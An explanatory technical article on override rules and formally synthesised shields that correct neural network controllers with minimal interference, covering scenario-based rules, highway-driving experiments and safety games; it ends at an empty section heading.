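# Synthesising override rules that change a neural network controller as little as possible

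## Neural network controllers and the rules placed over them

A neural network controller is a trained network that repeatedly reads a system's state and picks an action for it while the system runs. Engineers have built such controllers for cars, unmanned aircraft and allocating processors in a computing cluster. The networks often outperform hand-written software, but they also make mistakes that nobody foresaw. An override rule guards against these mistakes by replacing the network's action whenever a stated condition holds. Engineers often write such rules themselves, as a few extra lines of code around the network. Since 2015, researchers in formal methods (the part of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically) have developed algorithms that compute the rule from a written requirement instead. They call the result a shield, and it should guarantee the requirement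 while changing what the controller does as little as possible.

### The control loop

The system being controlled, such as a car, a water tank or a road junction, is called the plant. At each time step, the controller reads the plant's state, for example a car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, and issues one action. The plant then moves to a new state, which depends on the old state, the action and outside influences such as traffic or wind. Because each action affects later states, a bad action can cause damage long afterwards, and a single correction changes the states and actions that follow it.

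The network takes the state as a list of numbers and passes it through layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The last layer has one neuron for each available action, and the controller issues the action whose neuron gives the highest score. Some networks output a real number instead, such as a steering angle, but the control loop is otherwise the same. Training sets the weights. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train controllers, the network acts and receives rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward.

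### Why a trained network is hard to correct

An engineer cannot tell from a network's weights why one action scored higher than another. Katz (2020), in *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling*, calls deep networks extremely opaque, meaning that people can observe that they perform well without understanding how they reach their decisions.

Mathematical proof is one way around this. A verification tool takes a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs, then proves that every permitted input leads to a permitted output, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) ranked thirteen such tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* and still describe neural network verification as an open problem. Verification methods also leave open how to correct bad behaviour once it is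 found, as Katz notes.

Retraining a neural network controller to repair one decision can disturb others, because every input runs through the same weights. Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation*, explain that retraining a system engineers have already validated moves every trajectory a little, nobody can list what moved, and the engineers must repeat every test. Retraining can also take too long. The experiments in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) introduced obstacles one after another and compared retraining the whole network with a repair confined to a limited region. The local repair restored safety for every obstacle within the time budget, while full retraining often became infeasible. At two of the three learning rates (the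 step size of training), full retraining timed out in all 20 configurations.

Correcting a neural network controller without retraining it sometimes works. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), two language models wrote new weights directly into a faulty steering network, and both repaired it when they had feedback from a simulator. Without the simulator, two of ten attempts succeeded and three made the network worse.

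Li and colleagues took a different approach, which comes close to an override rule. They froze the controller of a simulated humanoid robot and added learned corrections around it. Each correction has an entry condition that excludes every state recorded in a protected successful run. Across four series of tests, the corrections added 62 recoveries over 192 disturbances and lost none of the original controller's successes. Without the exclusion, the robot recovered in 33 more cases but no longer finished eight of the protected runs.

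### Override rules

Katz defines an override rule as a triple ⟨P, Q, α⟩, where P is a condition on the network's inputs, Q is a condition on its outputs, and α is an action. If the current inputs satisfy P and the outputs satisfy Q, the system executes α, regardless of which action the network scored highest. Otherwise, the system executes the highest-scoring action.

His worked example is a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, three hidden neurons and two possible actions, y1 and y2. For x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the scores come out as y1 = 1 and y2 = 0, so the network picks y1. Now place this rule over it, where ∧ stands for "and":

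⟨x1 > 0 ∧ x2 < x1, true, y2⟩

Both parts of P hold, since 1 > 0 and 0 < 1. Q is "true", which every output satisfies. The rule therefore fires, and the system executes y2 instead of y1. For x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, the scores are 0 and 3. P fails because x1 is not positive, so the system executes the network's own choice, y2. If Katz had set Q to y2 > 10, the rule would not have fired on the first input either, because y2 scores 0 there.

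P is a condition on the network's input, and Q is a condition on its output. If Q is set to "true", the rule determines the action for every input that satisfies P, even where the network's choice would have been harmless. A narrower Q leaves the harmless choices unchanged. For example, a rule for DeepRM, a neural scheduler for computing clusters, substitutes the action "pass" only if the network assigns resources to a job that does not exist.

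Nothing in the triple guarantees that α is itself a good action, or that two rules never prescribe different actions at the same step. Whoever writes the rules has to see to both. (Katz's own proposal is to write them as small interacting programs, or scenarios.)

### Writing the requirement down

To compute the rule, an algorithm needs a specification, which is a requirement written in a formal language. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of a traffic light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller sets the lights for both roads and receives a signal when an emergency vehicle approaches. It must meet three requirements: the two roads never have green at the same time, both lights are red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both lights are red for at least one step between green on one road and green on the other.

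Two triples are enough for the first two requirements. One turns both lights red if an emergency vehicle is coming and the controller has chosen anything else. The other changes "both green" to, say, "highway green, farm road red" when no such vehicle is near. No triple that depends only on the present signal and output can enforce the third requirement, because whether the farm road may have green now depends on which road had it one step ago.

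Linear temporal logic handles requirements of this kind. It extends the ordinary "and", "or" and "not" with operators about time, and its formulas are true or false of a trace, the step-by-step record of what the system observed and did. Three operators carry most of the weight:

- "Always", written G: the formula G p holds if p is true at every step from now on. "Always, the two roads do not both have green" is the first traffic light requirement.
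- "Next", written X: the formula X p holds if p is true one step later. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, specify a water tank whose inlet valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. With steps of one second, half of that requirement reads G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)). Whenever the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it is still closed at the two steps after that.
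- "Until", written U: the formula p U q holds if p is true at every step before q first becomes true. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Shield Synthesis for Real*, give an example from a car engine. After a switch from power mode to normal mode, the relative error of the air-fuel ratio must stay below 0.02 until power mode returns. In its strict form the operator also requires q to come true at some point; a weaker form drops that demand.

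Specifications divide into safety and liveness properties, a distinction that matters a great deal for overriding. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Any violation can be detected after finitely many steps. For example, once two conflicting traffic lights have been green together, no later behaviour can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as a delivery drone reaching its destination. No finite record can refute this, since the drone might still arrive. With a deadline, however, the requirement becomes a safety property. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) classifies "the drone must reach the target within 30 minutes" this way, because the requirement has been violated if the drone has not arrived when the 30 minutes are over.

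Most shields enforce safety properties, because an algorithm can work out the last step at which an intervention can still prevent a violation. Liveness properties have no such step, since it is always possible to wait a little longer. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can still help with liveness indirectly, by keeping the system out of states in which the good outcome has become impossible. For example, it can keep a drone from running out of battery before it reaches its destination.

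### Shields and their two placements

A shield is an override component that an algorithm computes from a specification so that the controller and shield together satisfy it. Bloem and colleagues introduced the idea for hardware designs that were too complex to verify or that came from another company without source code. Their shield reads the design's inputs and outputs and corrects a wrong output within the same time step. It cannot halt the design or delay the output. Computing the shield requires only the critical properties, not the design's inner workings, which makes the approach attractive for neural networks. Alshiekh and colleagues applied the approach to reinforcement learning two years later.

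Bloem and colleagues require minimum interference as well as correctness, so that the shield preserves the many useful things the controller does that the specification does not mention. A shield that kept both traffic lights at red forever would meet all three requirements at that junction, but no car would ever cross.

There are two places to put a shield. A pre-shield sits before the controller. It takes the current state and returns the set of allowed actions, from which the controller then chooses. A post-shield sits after the controller and examines the action that the controller has already chosen. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, write the post-shield as a function of the state s and the chosen action a:

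σ(s, a) = a if a is allowed in s, and f(s, a) otherwise

The fallback function f supplies the replacement action. It might always return the same safe action, such as braking, or it might return the least risky action available or the allowed action that the network rates highest.

An action that is harmless now can lead to a safety violation ten steps later, so the definition of "allowed" has to account for later steps. In the strict version, an action is allowed only if the shield can still guarantee safety forever afterwards, which means that the plant stays inside a set of states called the "winning region". Pranger and Könighofer also treat a probabilistic version, which allows every action whose risk does not exceed a threshold. They define the risk of an action as the probability of a later violation, assuming the safest possible behaviour from then on.

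During training, a pre-shield requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of permitted actions. A post-shield is easier to attach, but it can interfere with learning because the reward may be for an action the network did not choose. The placement matters less once the network is trained. If the post-shield picks the allowed action that the network ranks highest, the result is the same as if the network had chosen from a pre-shield's list.

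To look ahead, the algorithm needs an abstraction, a simplified model of how the plant can behave. The guarantee holds only relative to that model, and Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield offers no protection against a danger the model leaves out. Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025) observe in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a computed shield can also be about as hard for people to interpret as the network it constrains. Pranger and Könighofer report that reinforcement learning researchers have made little use of shields so far, mainly because convenient tools are lacking and building the model takes expertise.

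### Four meanings of "as little as possible"

In addition to the hand-crafted rules of existing systems, Katz described newer techniques from formal methods that synthesise rules to affect the controller as little as possible. He cited two 2019 papers, by Avni and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues. The two papers measure the effect on the controller differently, and earlier work on shields used other measures. *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019) treats the choice of measure as a central issue in designing a shield.

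The choice changes which rule comes out best. Suppose that a car's controller keeps accelerating towards a slow lorry. One rule waits until the last safe moment and then brakes hard for a second. Another trims the throttle slightly for ten seconds. The first rule interferes at fewer steps, the second never moves the command far from what the network chose, and either could claim to disturb the network least. The literature offers four measures:

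- How often: the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues restricts the controller as rarely as possible, and forbids an action only if it could endanger safety.
- How long: Bloem and colleagues let the shield deviate from the controller for at most k consecutive steps after an error.
- How far: Wu and colleagues look for a correct output that differs as little as possible from the one the system produced.
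- At what cost: the designer sets a price on each change of action, and the algorithm weighs the total against how well the plant performs, for example against the length of the queues at a junction.

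## Override rules written by hand

Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained DeepRM, the cluster scheduler mentioned in the previous section. The network's inputs are the processor capacity and memory in use and the needs of each waiting job. It then scores eleven actions: one for each of the ten slots in the job queue, and "pass", which ends the time step without scheduling anything more. When fewer than ten jobs are waiting, the network still scores the empty slots, and one of them can get the highest score. The override rule then changes the action to "pass".

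In the simulator of Mao and colleagues, an invalid choice already moves the clock on by one step, just as a pass does. The rule only makes this explicit, so it barely changes the controller's behaviour, but it also does not prevent the delay that the mistake causes. The clock stands still while the network chooses, so that it can schedule several jobs within one time step, and restarts when the network passes or makes an invalid choice. If two real jobs are waiting and the cluster has room for both, a network that picks an empty slot leaves them waiting, with or without the rule.

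### How the rules pile up

Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, found other faults in DeepRM when they used a verification tool to check four requirements on a DeepRM network. Small jobs needed a tenth of the cluster for one time step, and large jobs needed all of it for twenty. The network met the requirement to always schedule a single waiting large job when the cluster is idle, but it failed the other three. With the cluster half used and five small jobs waiting, it sometimes schedules none of them. With the cluster full and five jobs waiting, whether all small or all large, it sometimes tries to schedule one when it should pass. Some of the inputs that can trigger these mistakes seem irrelevant to scheduling, because DeepRM includes them only so that people can view the state as a picture.

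Kazak and colleagues suggest using such counterexamples to find where a network needs overriding, though they add that some deployed systems may already contain checks of this kind. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) later traced DeepRM's failures to a bias in the training result. The network favours the second job in the queue and may fail to pass when it should. For two of the requirements, the counterexamples were the general case, so a rule against this fault would fire often.

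Katz objects to writing these rules as loose if-statements around the network. When two apply at once, it is unclear which has priority. The logic is inside the code, where people who did not write it have trouble seeing it. The code also grows with every fault somebody discovers.

The priority problem already appears with two rules, because the outcome can depend on which runs first. Suppose an engineer adds a second rule to DeepRM that changes "pass" to scheduling the first waiting job that fits, if there is one. Slots 1 and 2 hold small jobs, and there is room for both, but the network picks slot 4, which is empty. If the new rule runs first, it does nothing, because the action is not "pass". The old rule then changes the action to "pass", and the cluster idles. If the old rule runs first, it changes the action to "pass", and the new rule then changes that to "schedule slot 1".

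### Scenarios that request, wait for and block events

Katz's alternative is scenario-based modelling, an established way to build software from small independent programs called scenarios. Each scenario covers one aspect of the system's behaviour, and the scenarios interact only through events, such as "a new input arrives" or "the system executes action y2". Each time the program must choose the next event, every scenario declares which events it requests, which it waits for, and which it blocks. A scenario that waits for an event reacts if the event happens but does not request it.

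A selection mechanism then picks an event that at least one scenario requests and no scenario blocks. If scenario i requests the set of events Rᵢ and blocks the set Bᵢ, the candidates are

(R₁ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ) \ (B₁ ∪ … ∪ Bₙ)

that is, everything on any scenario's request list minus everything on any block list. Each scenario that requested or waited for the chosen event moves to its next state and makes new declarations. A scenario can therefore count and remember, which the triple ⟨P, Q, α⟩ cannot do unless the network's inputs happen to include the history.

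The network joins this system as one more scenario. A control step runs as follows:

1. An input event arrives with the plant's current state. The network's scenario and the rules have been waiting for it.
2. The network's scenario computes the scores and requests the possible actions, ranked by score.
3. Each rule whose condition holds blocks the actions it forbids.
4. The selection mechanism takes the highest-scoring action that no rule blocks, and the system executes it.
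5. Any rule that was waiting for this action updates its own record.

In this form, the DeepRM rule blocks every slot that holds no job. Suppose again that jobs are waiting in slots 1 and 2, and that the network gives the empty slot 4 a score of 0.5, slot 2 a score of 0.3, "pass" 0.15 and slot 1 0.05. The fixed replacement executes "pass", although the network rated slot 2 twice as high. With blocking, the job in slot 2 is scheduled instead, and because the clock has not moved, the network can then schedule the job in slot 1 as well. Both versions intervene at the same step, so they score the same on how often they interfere. However, the fixed replacement discards the network's whole ranking, while blocking removes only the forbidden actions and keeps the order of the rest.

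Blocking also solves the priority problem. The second rule now blocks "pass" while a waiting job fits. The candidates are slots 1 and 2 whichever rule comes first, and the system schedules slot 2.

The network's second choice may also be poor, because it comes from the same scores that ranked an empty slot first. Katz gives code for the rules but no measurements of how often they fire or how the scheduler performs with them.

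### A rule against getting stuck

Katz's other example is for Custard, a neural controller that sets how fast a computer sends data over an internet connection. The network takes a short history of throughput, losses, delays and its own earlier sending rates, and it outputs a change to the rate. If a connection is alone on a link and uses a tenth of the link's capacity, no data is lost and the delay stays constant. If the network then outputs "no change", its next input will be identical, so it will output "no change" again, and nine tenths of the capacity will stay unused forever.

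The rule counts identical rounds. After ten, it blocks the action from the previous round, and the network's next-ranked action is used instead.

This rule is meant to ensure that the connection eventually uses the available bandwidth, which is a liveness property, but it enforces only a safety property, a deadline on repetition. Changing the rate once does not guarantee a lasting increase, because the next-ranked action may lower the rate, or the network may undo an increase one round later. The rule also cannot distinguish a stuck connection from one that has settled at the right rate, because both produce identical rounds. In the second case, it overrides a good decision. However, if the count restarts after each intervention, the rule changes at most one action in eleven.

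Custard may not have needed Katz's rule. Engineers had reason to fear the fault it covers, but nobody had found it. Kazak and colleagues had searched for an input on which the network keeps the rate constant and then receives the same input again, and they found none. They also found none when they let the sending and received rates differ slightly. This is good evidence but not conclusive. Their tool could not handle the smooth functions in Custard's neurons, so they trained and tested a similar network that used ReLU instead. They also looked only for a state that repeats immediately, not for longer cycles.

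### Two rules that deadlock

Scenarios can contradict each other even if each is sensible on its own. Katz shows this by adding a second rule to his worked example from the previous section. The first rule, which forces y2 whenever x1 > 0 and x2 < x1, becomes a scenario that blocks y1. The second rule blocks y2 after three rounds of y2. If the first rule's condition holds in the fourth round, the two rules together block both actions, and the system halts.

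A model checker can find this before anyone deploys the rules. It is a program that searches the states a system can reach for one that violates a requirement. Kazak and colleagues write their query for safety violations in this form:

∃ s₁, …, sₖ : I(s₁) ∧ (sᵢ₊₁ ∈ E(sᵢ) for every i < k) ∧ (B(sᵢ) for some i ≤ k)

Here I(s) means s is an initial state, E(s) is the set of states that can follow s, and B(s) means s is bad. The query checks whether some chain of at most k states leads from an initial state to a bad one. When the query is used to look for deadlocks, a state is bad if the rules block every action in it.

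For Katz's two rules, only two facts about a state matter: whether the first rule's condition holds, and how many times in a row the system has executed y2. The search finds no chain with k = 3, but with k = 4 it returns one in which x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 in every round. The first rule forces y2 in the first three rounds, which brings the count to three and leaves no permitted action in the fourth. The network's weights don't affect this chain, because the rule determines the actions. They do affect another chain, in which three rounds of x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 are followed by a round of x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. The network selects y2 in the first three rounds without a rule forcing it, and the fourth ends in the same deadlock.

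When a conflict depends on the network, the checker can either pass the question to a neural network verification tool, which is slow, or assume that the network might choose any action at any time. This assumption produces some false alarms but misses no deadlock within the search bound.

The checker returns the chain of inputs, but the engineer still has to decide which rule takes priority. This is better than using if-statements, because two if-statements with the same contradiction would never halt the system. The system would execute whatever the last line assigned and break the other requirement without anyone noticing.

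### Case studies on a robot and a network connection

*Enhancing Deep Learning with Scenario-Based Override Rules* (Ashrov and Katz, 2023) applied scenario-based rules to two larger controllers. The first was Aurora, which, like Custard, controls the sending rate of an internet connection. The rules gave Aurora a scavenger mode, in which the connection carries traffic that can wait, such as a software update, and backs off when other connections need the link. Because these rules give Aurora a different job from ordinary congestion control, rather than repairing a fault, they are meant to interfere heavily with the controller.

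The second controller steered a Turtlebot3, a small wheeled robot, through mazes. Ashrov and Katz used trained networks whose success rates ranged from 4% to 96%. They ran each network from 100 starting points and recorded collisions, mazes solved and the number of steps.

In the work on these controllers, a scenario could request or block an event but not alter it. To replace one output with another, Ashrov and Katz had to pass it through an additional "proxy" event, which complicated the other scenarios. They therefore extended scenario-based modelling with modifier scenarios, which can replace the selected event with another. This suits a controller like Aurora, which outputs a number and so has no list of scored alternatives to fall back on. But it brings back the fixed replacement, and how much of the network's original decision is preserved depends on whoever writes the modifier.

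Ashrov and Katz did not record how often the rules fired. The closest measure of interference is the number of steps, since a robot that a rule keeps turning aside takes longer to leave the maze. This measure is rough because it combines the rule's corrections with everything the network does afterwards, and a robot that would have crashed without the rule has no complete route for comparison. The missing count matters most for the best network, because about 96 of its 100 runs succeed without the rule and any change to those runs is unnecessary.

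### A highway enforcer with checked rules

A 2025 experiment did count the changes. Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, placed hand-written rules over neural networks that drive a car on a simulated highway. At each decision, the network picks one of five actions: faster, slower, no change, or a move to the left or right lane. The rules compare the gap to the vehicle ahead with a safe distance from a published model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety:

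d = max{0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2·β_min) − v_f² / (2·β_max)}

In this formula, v_r is the speed of the network's car, v_f is the speed of the vehicle ahead, and ρ is the time until the car can react. The first two terms give the distance the car covers in that time if it accelerates at its maximum rate a. The third term is the distance it needs to stop from the speed it has then reached, if it brakes at the rate β_min. The last term subtracts the stopping distance of the vehicle ahead, which may brake as hard as β_max.

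One rule outputs "slower" when the gap is d or less. Another outputs "faster" when the gap exceeds d by a set percentage, for example 70%. A third moves the car to the right when that lane is free. Bombarda and colleagues also tried a stricter braking rule, which replaces d with the distance for the worst case, where the car is at top speed and the vehicle ahead is standing still.

Bombarda and colleagues wrote the rules in Asmeta, a set of tools for modelling systems as state machines and checking the models. They avoided contradictions by making the conditions mutually exclusive, so that at most one rule can fire at any step. As a result, the rules are no longer independent. When they added the keep-right rule, they also had to give the braking rule the extra condition that the right lane is not free. With scenarios, the old rule could have stayed as it was. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues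 (2026) address rule changes with a framework whose formal model lets engineers add or remove social, legal and ethical rules. They use firefighting drones as their example.

Bombarda and colleagues first wrote the requirements in linear temporal logic, but the model checker could not prove them, so they restated the requirements as invariants, conditions that hold in every reachable state. One invariant guarantees that the rules do not interfere when the gap lies between the braking and acceleration thresholds, so the car executes the network's own action. The proofs cover the rule model but not the traffic around the car, and the evidence on collisions comes from simulation.

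The simulations used two kinds of network, one trained to drive well and one trained to crash. Each configuration ran 50 times for up to 100 simulated seconds. Crashes ended 210 of the 400 runs without rules, compared with one of the 800 runs with rules. The networks trained to crash accounted for 200 of the 210 crashes, one in every run they made without rules. The ordinary networks crashed in ten of their 200 runs without rules, always on the highway with several lanes. The one crash with rules happened because the car could observe only the four nearest vehicles ahead, which for a time did not include the one in its own lane. Making decisions twice a second instead of once fixed this, and 50 further runs produced no crashes.

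Bombarda and colleagues also recorded the share of the network's actions that the rules changed, which they list with the computing overhead. On average it ranged from about 15% to 63%, depending on the configuration. For the networks trained to crash, it was never below 48%, which is what one would hope for. The figures for the ordinary network on a single lane are more awkward, because that network never crashed. These are the averages with one decision per second:

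| Rules | Actions changed | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.97 km |
| Brake below the worst-case distance | 14.7% | 0.08 km |
| Brake below d | 21.1% | 0.89 km |
| Brake below d, accelerate when far behind | 40.3% | 1.44 km |

None of these changes prevented a crash in the test. The last set of rules changed the most actions, but many of those changes were meant to make up for the network driving too slowly. With these rules, the car went about 50% farther than with the network alone.

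The strictest braking rule changed the fewest actions but damaged the car's driving by far the most. It slowed the car early on, until the vehicle ahead was out of sight. The rules switch off when there is no vehicle to observe, and the network then slowed the car further until it stopped. After that there was nothing to override, so the number of changed actions stayed low.

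## Intervening only when safety would otherwise be lost

The highway rules of Bombarda and colleagues brake when the gap falls below a distance the engineers had to choose, and the most cautious choice brought the car to a standstill. An algorithm can instead compute the last safe moment to intervene by treating control as a game against everything the controller cannot influence.

### The safety game

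In a safety game, the shield plays against an opponent that represents wind, traffic and other outside influences. The game has a finite set S of states, some of them unsafe, and a finite set A of actions. In each turn, the shield picks an action a in the current state s, and the opponent then picks the next state from T(s, a), the set of all states that could follow. The shield wins if play never reaches an unsafe state. A strategy that wins against every opponent is therefore safe whatever the outside influences do.

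For example, a car at distance d from a wall has a speed v of 0, 1, 2 or 3. At each step it brakes, coasts or accelerates, which changes v by −1, 0 or +1, and then it moves v units towards the wall. (Braking at speed 0 and accelerating at speed 3 leave v unchanged.) The car crashes if d falls below 0, but it may stop at d = 0. A state is a pair (d, v). Nothing disturbs the car, so each set T(s, a) contains one state and the opponent has no choice to make.

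The algorithm starts with W₀, the set of all states that are not unsafe. In each round, it removes the states from which the opponent can force play out of the set, whatever the shield does:

Wᵢ₊₁ = { s ∈ Wᵢ : T(s, a) ⊆ Wᵢ for some action a }

It stops when a round removes nothing, and the states that remain form the winning region W.

For the car, the first round removes (0, 2), (0, 3) and (1, 3), because even a braking car would move farther than the distance left. The second round removes (2, 3). Braking there leads to (0, 2), which the first round removed, and coasting leads into the wall. The third round removes nothing. The winning region therefore contains every distance at speeds 0 and 1, distances of at least 1 at speed 2, and distances of at least 3 at speed 3. In one formula, this is

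d ≥ v(v − 1)/2

The right-hand side is the braking distance. A car that brakes at every step moves v − 1 units, then v − 2, and so on down to 0, for a total of v(v − 1)/2.

Könighofer and colleagues describe the same computation as starting from the set of unsafe states and working backwards through the graph, adding each state from which the opponent can force play into the set. The running time is linear in the size of the graph.

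### Why the shield is maximally permissive

The shield allows an action a in state s exactly when T(s, a) ⊆ W. For the car, this depends only on the distance and the new speed v′. After the move, the distance is d − v′, which must be at least v′(v′ − 1)/2, so the shield allows the new speed if

d ≥ v′(v′ + 1)/2

A new speed of 1 needs a distance of 1, a speed of 2 needs 3, and a speed of 3 needs 6.

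At (5, 3), the shield blocks coasting, although the car would not hit anything yet. Coasting leads to (2, 3), braking from there leads to (0, 2), and the next move hits the wall whatever the car does. Braking at (5, 3) leads to (3, 2), which is inside the region.

The shield never runs out of actions, because a state stays in W only if some action leads back into W against every reply. No safe rule can allow more than the shield does. If the shield blocks an action a, the opponent can answer a by moving to a state outside W. That state is either unsafe or one that the algorithm removed in some round. From a removed state, the opponent can answer every action by moving to an unsafe state or to one removed in an earlier round. Play therefore reaches an unsafe state after finitely many steps, and a rule that allowed a could not prevent this.

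Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, call a winning strategy maximally permissive if it allows every course of events that some winning strategy allows. For safety games, this strategy is unique and depends only on the current state. An algorithm can compute it in time proportional to |S|·|A|, a classical result that *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) restates.

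### Two hand-written rules for the same car

An engineer might write a rule that looks one step ahead and blocks an action only if the next move would hit the wall. A more cautious engineer might write "brake whenever d ≤ 8". To compare them with the shield, suppose the car starts at (11, 0) and the network always chooses the highest speed it can reach. Without overrides, the car passes through (10, 1), (8, 2), (5, 3) and (2, 3). When the shield blocks an action, suppose it substitutes the fastest one that it allows. (How to choose among several safe actions is a separate question.)

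| Rule | First override | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Crashes from (2, 3) |
| Look one step ahead | (2, 3) | Crashes from (0, 2) |
| Shield | (5, 3) | Stops at the wall |
| Brake whenever d ≤ 8 | (8, 2) | Parks 7 units from the wall |

The one-step rule allows coasting at (5, 3) and intervenes one step later, when braking can no longer keep the car safe. The braking rule is safe, but it overrides harmless actions. At (8, 2), for example, braking to (7, 1), coasting to (6, 2) and accelerating to (5, 3) all keep the car in the winning region. Once the car has stopped, the rule also overrides every attempt to start again.

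A different threshold does not solve this. The smallest safe threshold is d ≤ 5, and a car that arrives there at speed 1 still parks five units short. The safe distance depends on speed, so a rule that doesn't depend on speed must be set for the highest speed. For this car, an engineer could work out the safe condition, d ≥ v′(v′ + 1)/2, by hand. The algorithm needs only the table of possible moves, so it also works where no such formula exists.

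Looking further ahead also helps. For this car, a rule that checks every sequence of three steps blocks exactly what the shield blocks, though a higher top speed would require a longer search. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021), Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues used this kind of search for game-playing networks. They wrote 42 safety properties for 31 Atari games and found that the best available networks violated most of them. Their shield searches a limited number of steps ahead in the game's emulator, so it needs no separate model. It made the networks safer, but a danger beyond the search limit can still become unavoidable before the shield detects it.

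The shield is the least restrictive safe rule at each step, but it does not always override the network least often over a whole run. Suppose a network accelerates at (8, 2) but would brake to a stop on its own from (6, 2). A single override at (8, 2), from accelerating to coasting, would then be enough. The shield allows the acceleration because it is safe, and may then have to override the network at each of the next four steps. To override less often, the rule would have to account for what this particular network does next, which the game excludes by design.

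### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes a finite model that includes everything the plant can do. Suppose a tailwind may carry the moving car one unit farther at any step. The winning region then shrinks to distances of at least 2 at speed 2 and at least 5 at speed 3, and the shield must block acceleration at (8, 2). A shield computed without the wind would allow it, and the car could crash. If the model includes a wind that never blows, the shield blocks harmless actions.

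Alshiekh and colleagues make the dependence on the model explicit in their game. If the plant does something the model rules out, the game counts as won from then on, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. The shield also has to start inside the winning region. Other kinds of shield deal with what to do after an error has taken the plant outside that region.

The shield also depends on accurate information about the current state. If the car's sensor can be off by one unit, a reading of 6 might mean a distance of 5, so the shield has to block a speed of 3 that it would allow with a perfect sensor. Könighofer and colleagues note that computing a good strategy under partial observation is hard and sometimes undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. A shield can stay safe by allowing only some of the safe actions, but then it is no longer maximally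 permissive.

The specification must be a pure safety property. Suppose the car also has to reach the wall eventually. A rule can meet this requirement by letting the car wait for any fixed number of steps before making it drive. But a rule permissive enough to include all of these rules would let the car wait for ever, which breaks the requirement. *Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, 2002) shows more generally that in parity games, which can express liveness properties, there may be no winning strategy that includes the behaviour of all the others.

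A similar difficulty arises when the safety limit is a probability. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, the chance of a violation within four steps must not exceed 0.1, and a controller can meet this limit only if it takes a risky action B at most once. The probabilistic shield described earlier checks each step separately and assumes the safest behaviour afterwards, so it allows B every time, and a controller that takes B repeatedly exceeds the limit. A shield could track the risks already taken, but it would be harder to compute and would block actions because of past risks that caused no violation. Forbidding B altogether works in this example, but forbidding risky actions in other cases can leave the controller with no action at all. Könighofer and colleagues choose to check each step separately, so their shield is permissive but does not guarantee the limit over the whole run.

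An absolute safety guarantee can reduce the reward a controller earns. In one experiment, a simulated drone had to deliver a package past buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that the wind would push it off course. With a shield that allowed no risk over the next 20 steps, the drone learned to fly the long way round and earned a lower final reward. With risk limits of 3% and 5%, it flew between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls. It also learned faster and earned more than with the strict shield or no shield.

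### Shields around a learning controller

The game is much older than shields. Könighofer and colleagues relate shielding to supervisory control theory, a field from the 1980s that studies how a high-level controller can disable some actions of a lower-level one. In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues used the game to protect a controller that is still learning. The designer of the shield does not need to know the controller's reward.

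The game combines two automata, which are simple state machines. One tracks whether the specification still holds, and the other describes what the plant can do. Each game state consists of one state from each automaton. The model can leave out everything that doesn't affect safety. In the water tank example, the learner tries to save heating energy, but the model contains only the water level and the valve.

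The tank holds 100 litres. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. Each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow with no outflow could add 6 litres and the level must stay below 100. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve until the tank holds at least 4 litres. These thresholds follow from the specification and the model, but they are the kind an engineer would write by hand.

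Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four settings:

- In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions without hitting walls or a moving opponent, and in one of them without staying on a bomb for more than two steps. Computing the shields took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds. Only the unshielded robots received negative rewards.
- A neural network learned to drive a simulated car around a block. The shield took 2 seconds to compute and received only one kind of information, namely on which side a wall was closer than 60 pixels. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.
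- In the Atari game Seaquest, a shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. The network's score stayed about the same, and the violations disappeared.
- In the water tank, learners with and without a shield found an optimal way of working the valve, but the shielded ones got there much sooner. Computing the shield took less than a second.

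The experiments report rewards but not how often the shields intervened. The claim of minimal interference therefore rests on the proof, which shows that each blocked action could have led to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. The rewards do show that the shields did little to reduce these learners' performance. However, the models were tiny, and two of the four settings used tables of values instead of neural networks.

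Pranger and Könighofer later found similar benefits when they trained networks in a grid world where an adversary tries to catch the agent. An agent with a shield that allowed no risk soon learned to reach its goal, while an agent without a shield kept being caught throughout training and earned little reward. Their software now generates the model for such grid worlds automatically, but it still stores every state separately, which restricts it to small state spaces.

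### The cost of the state space

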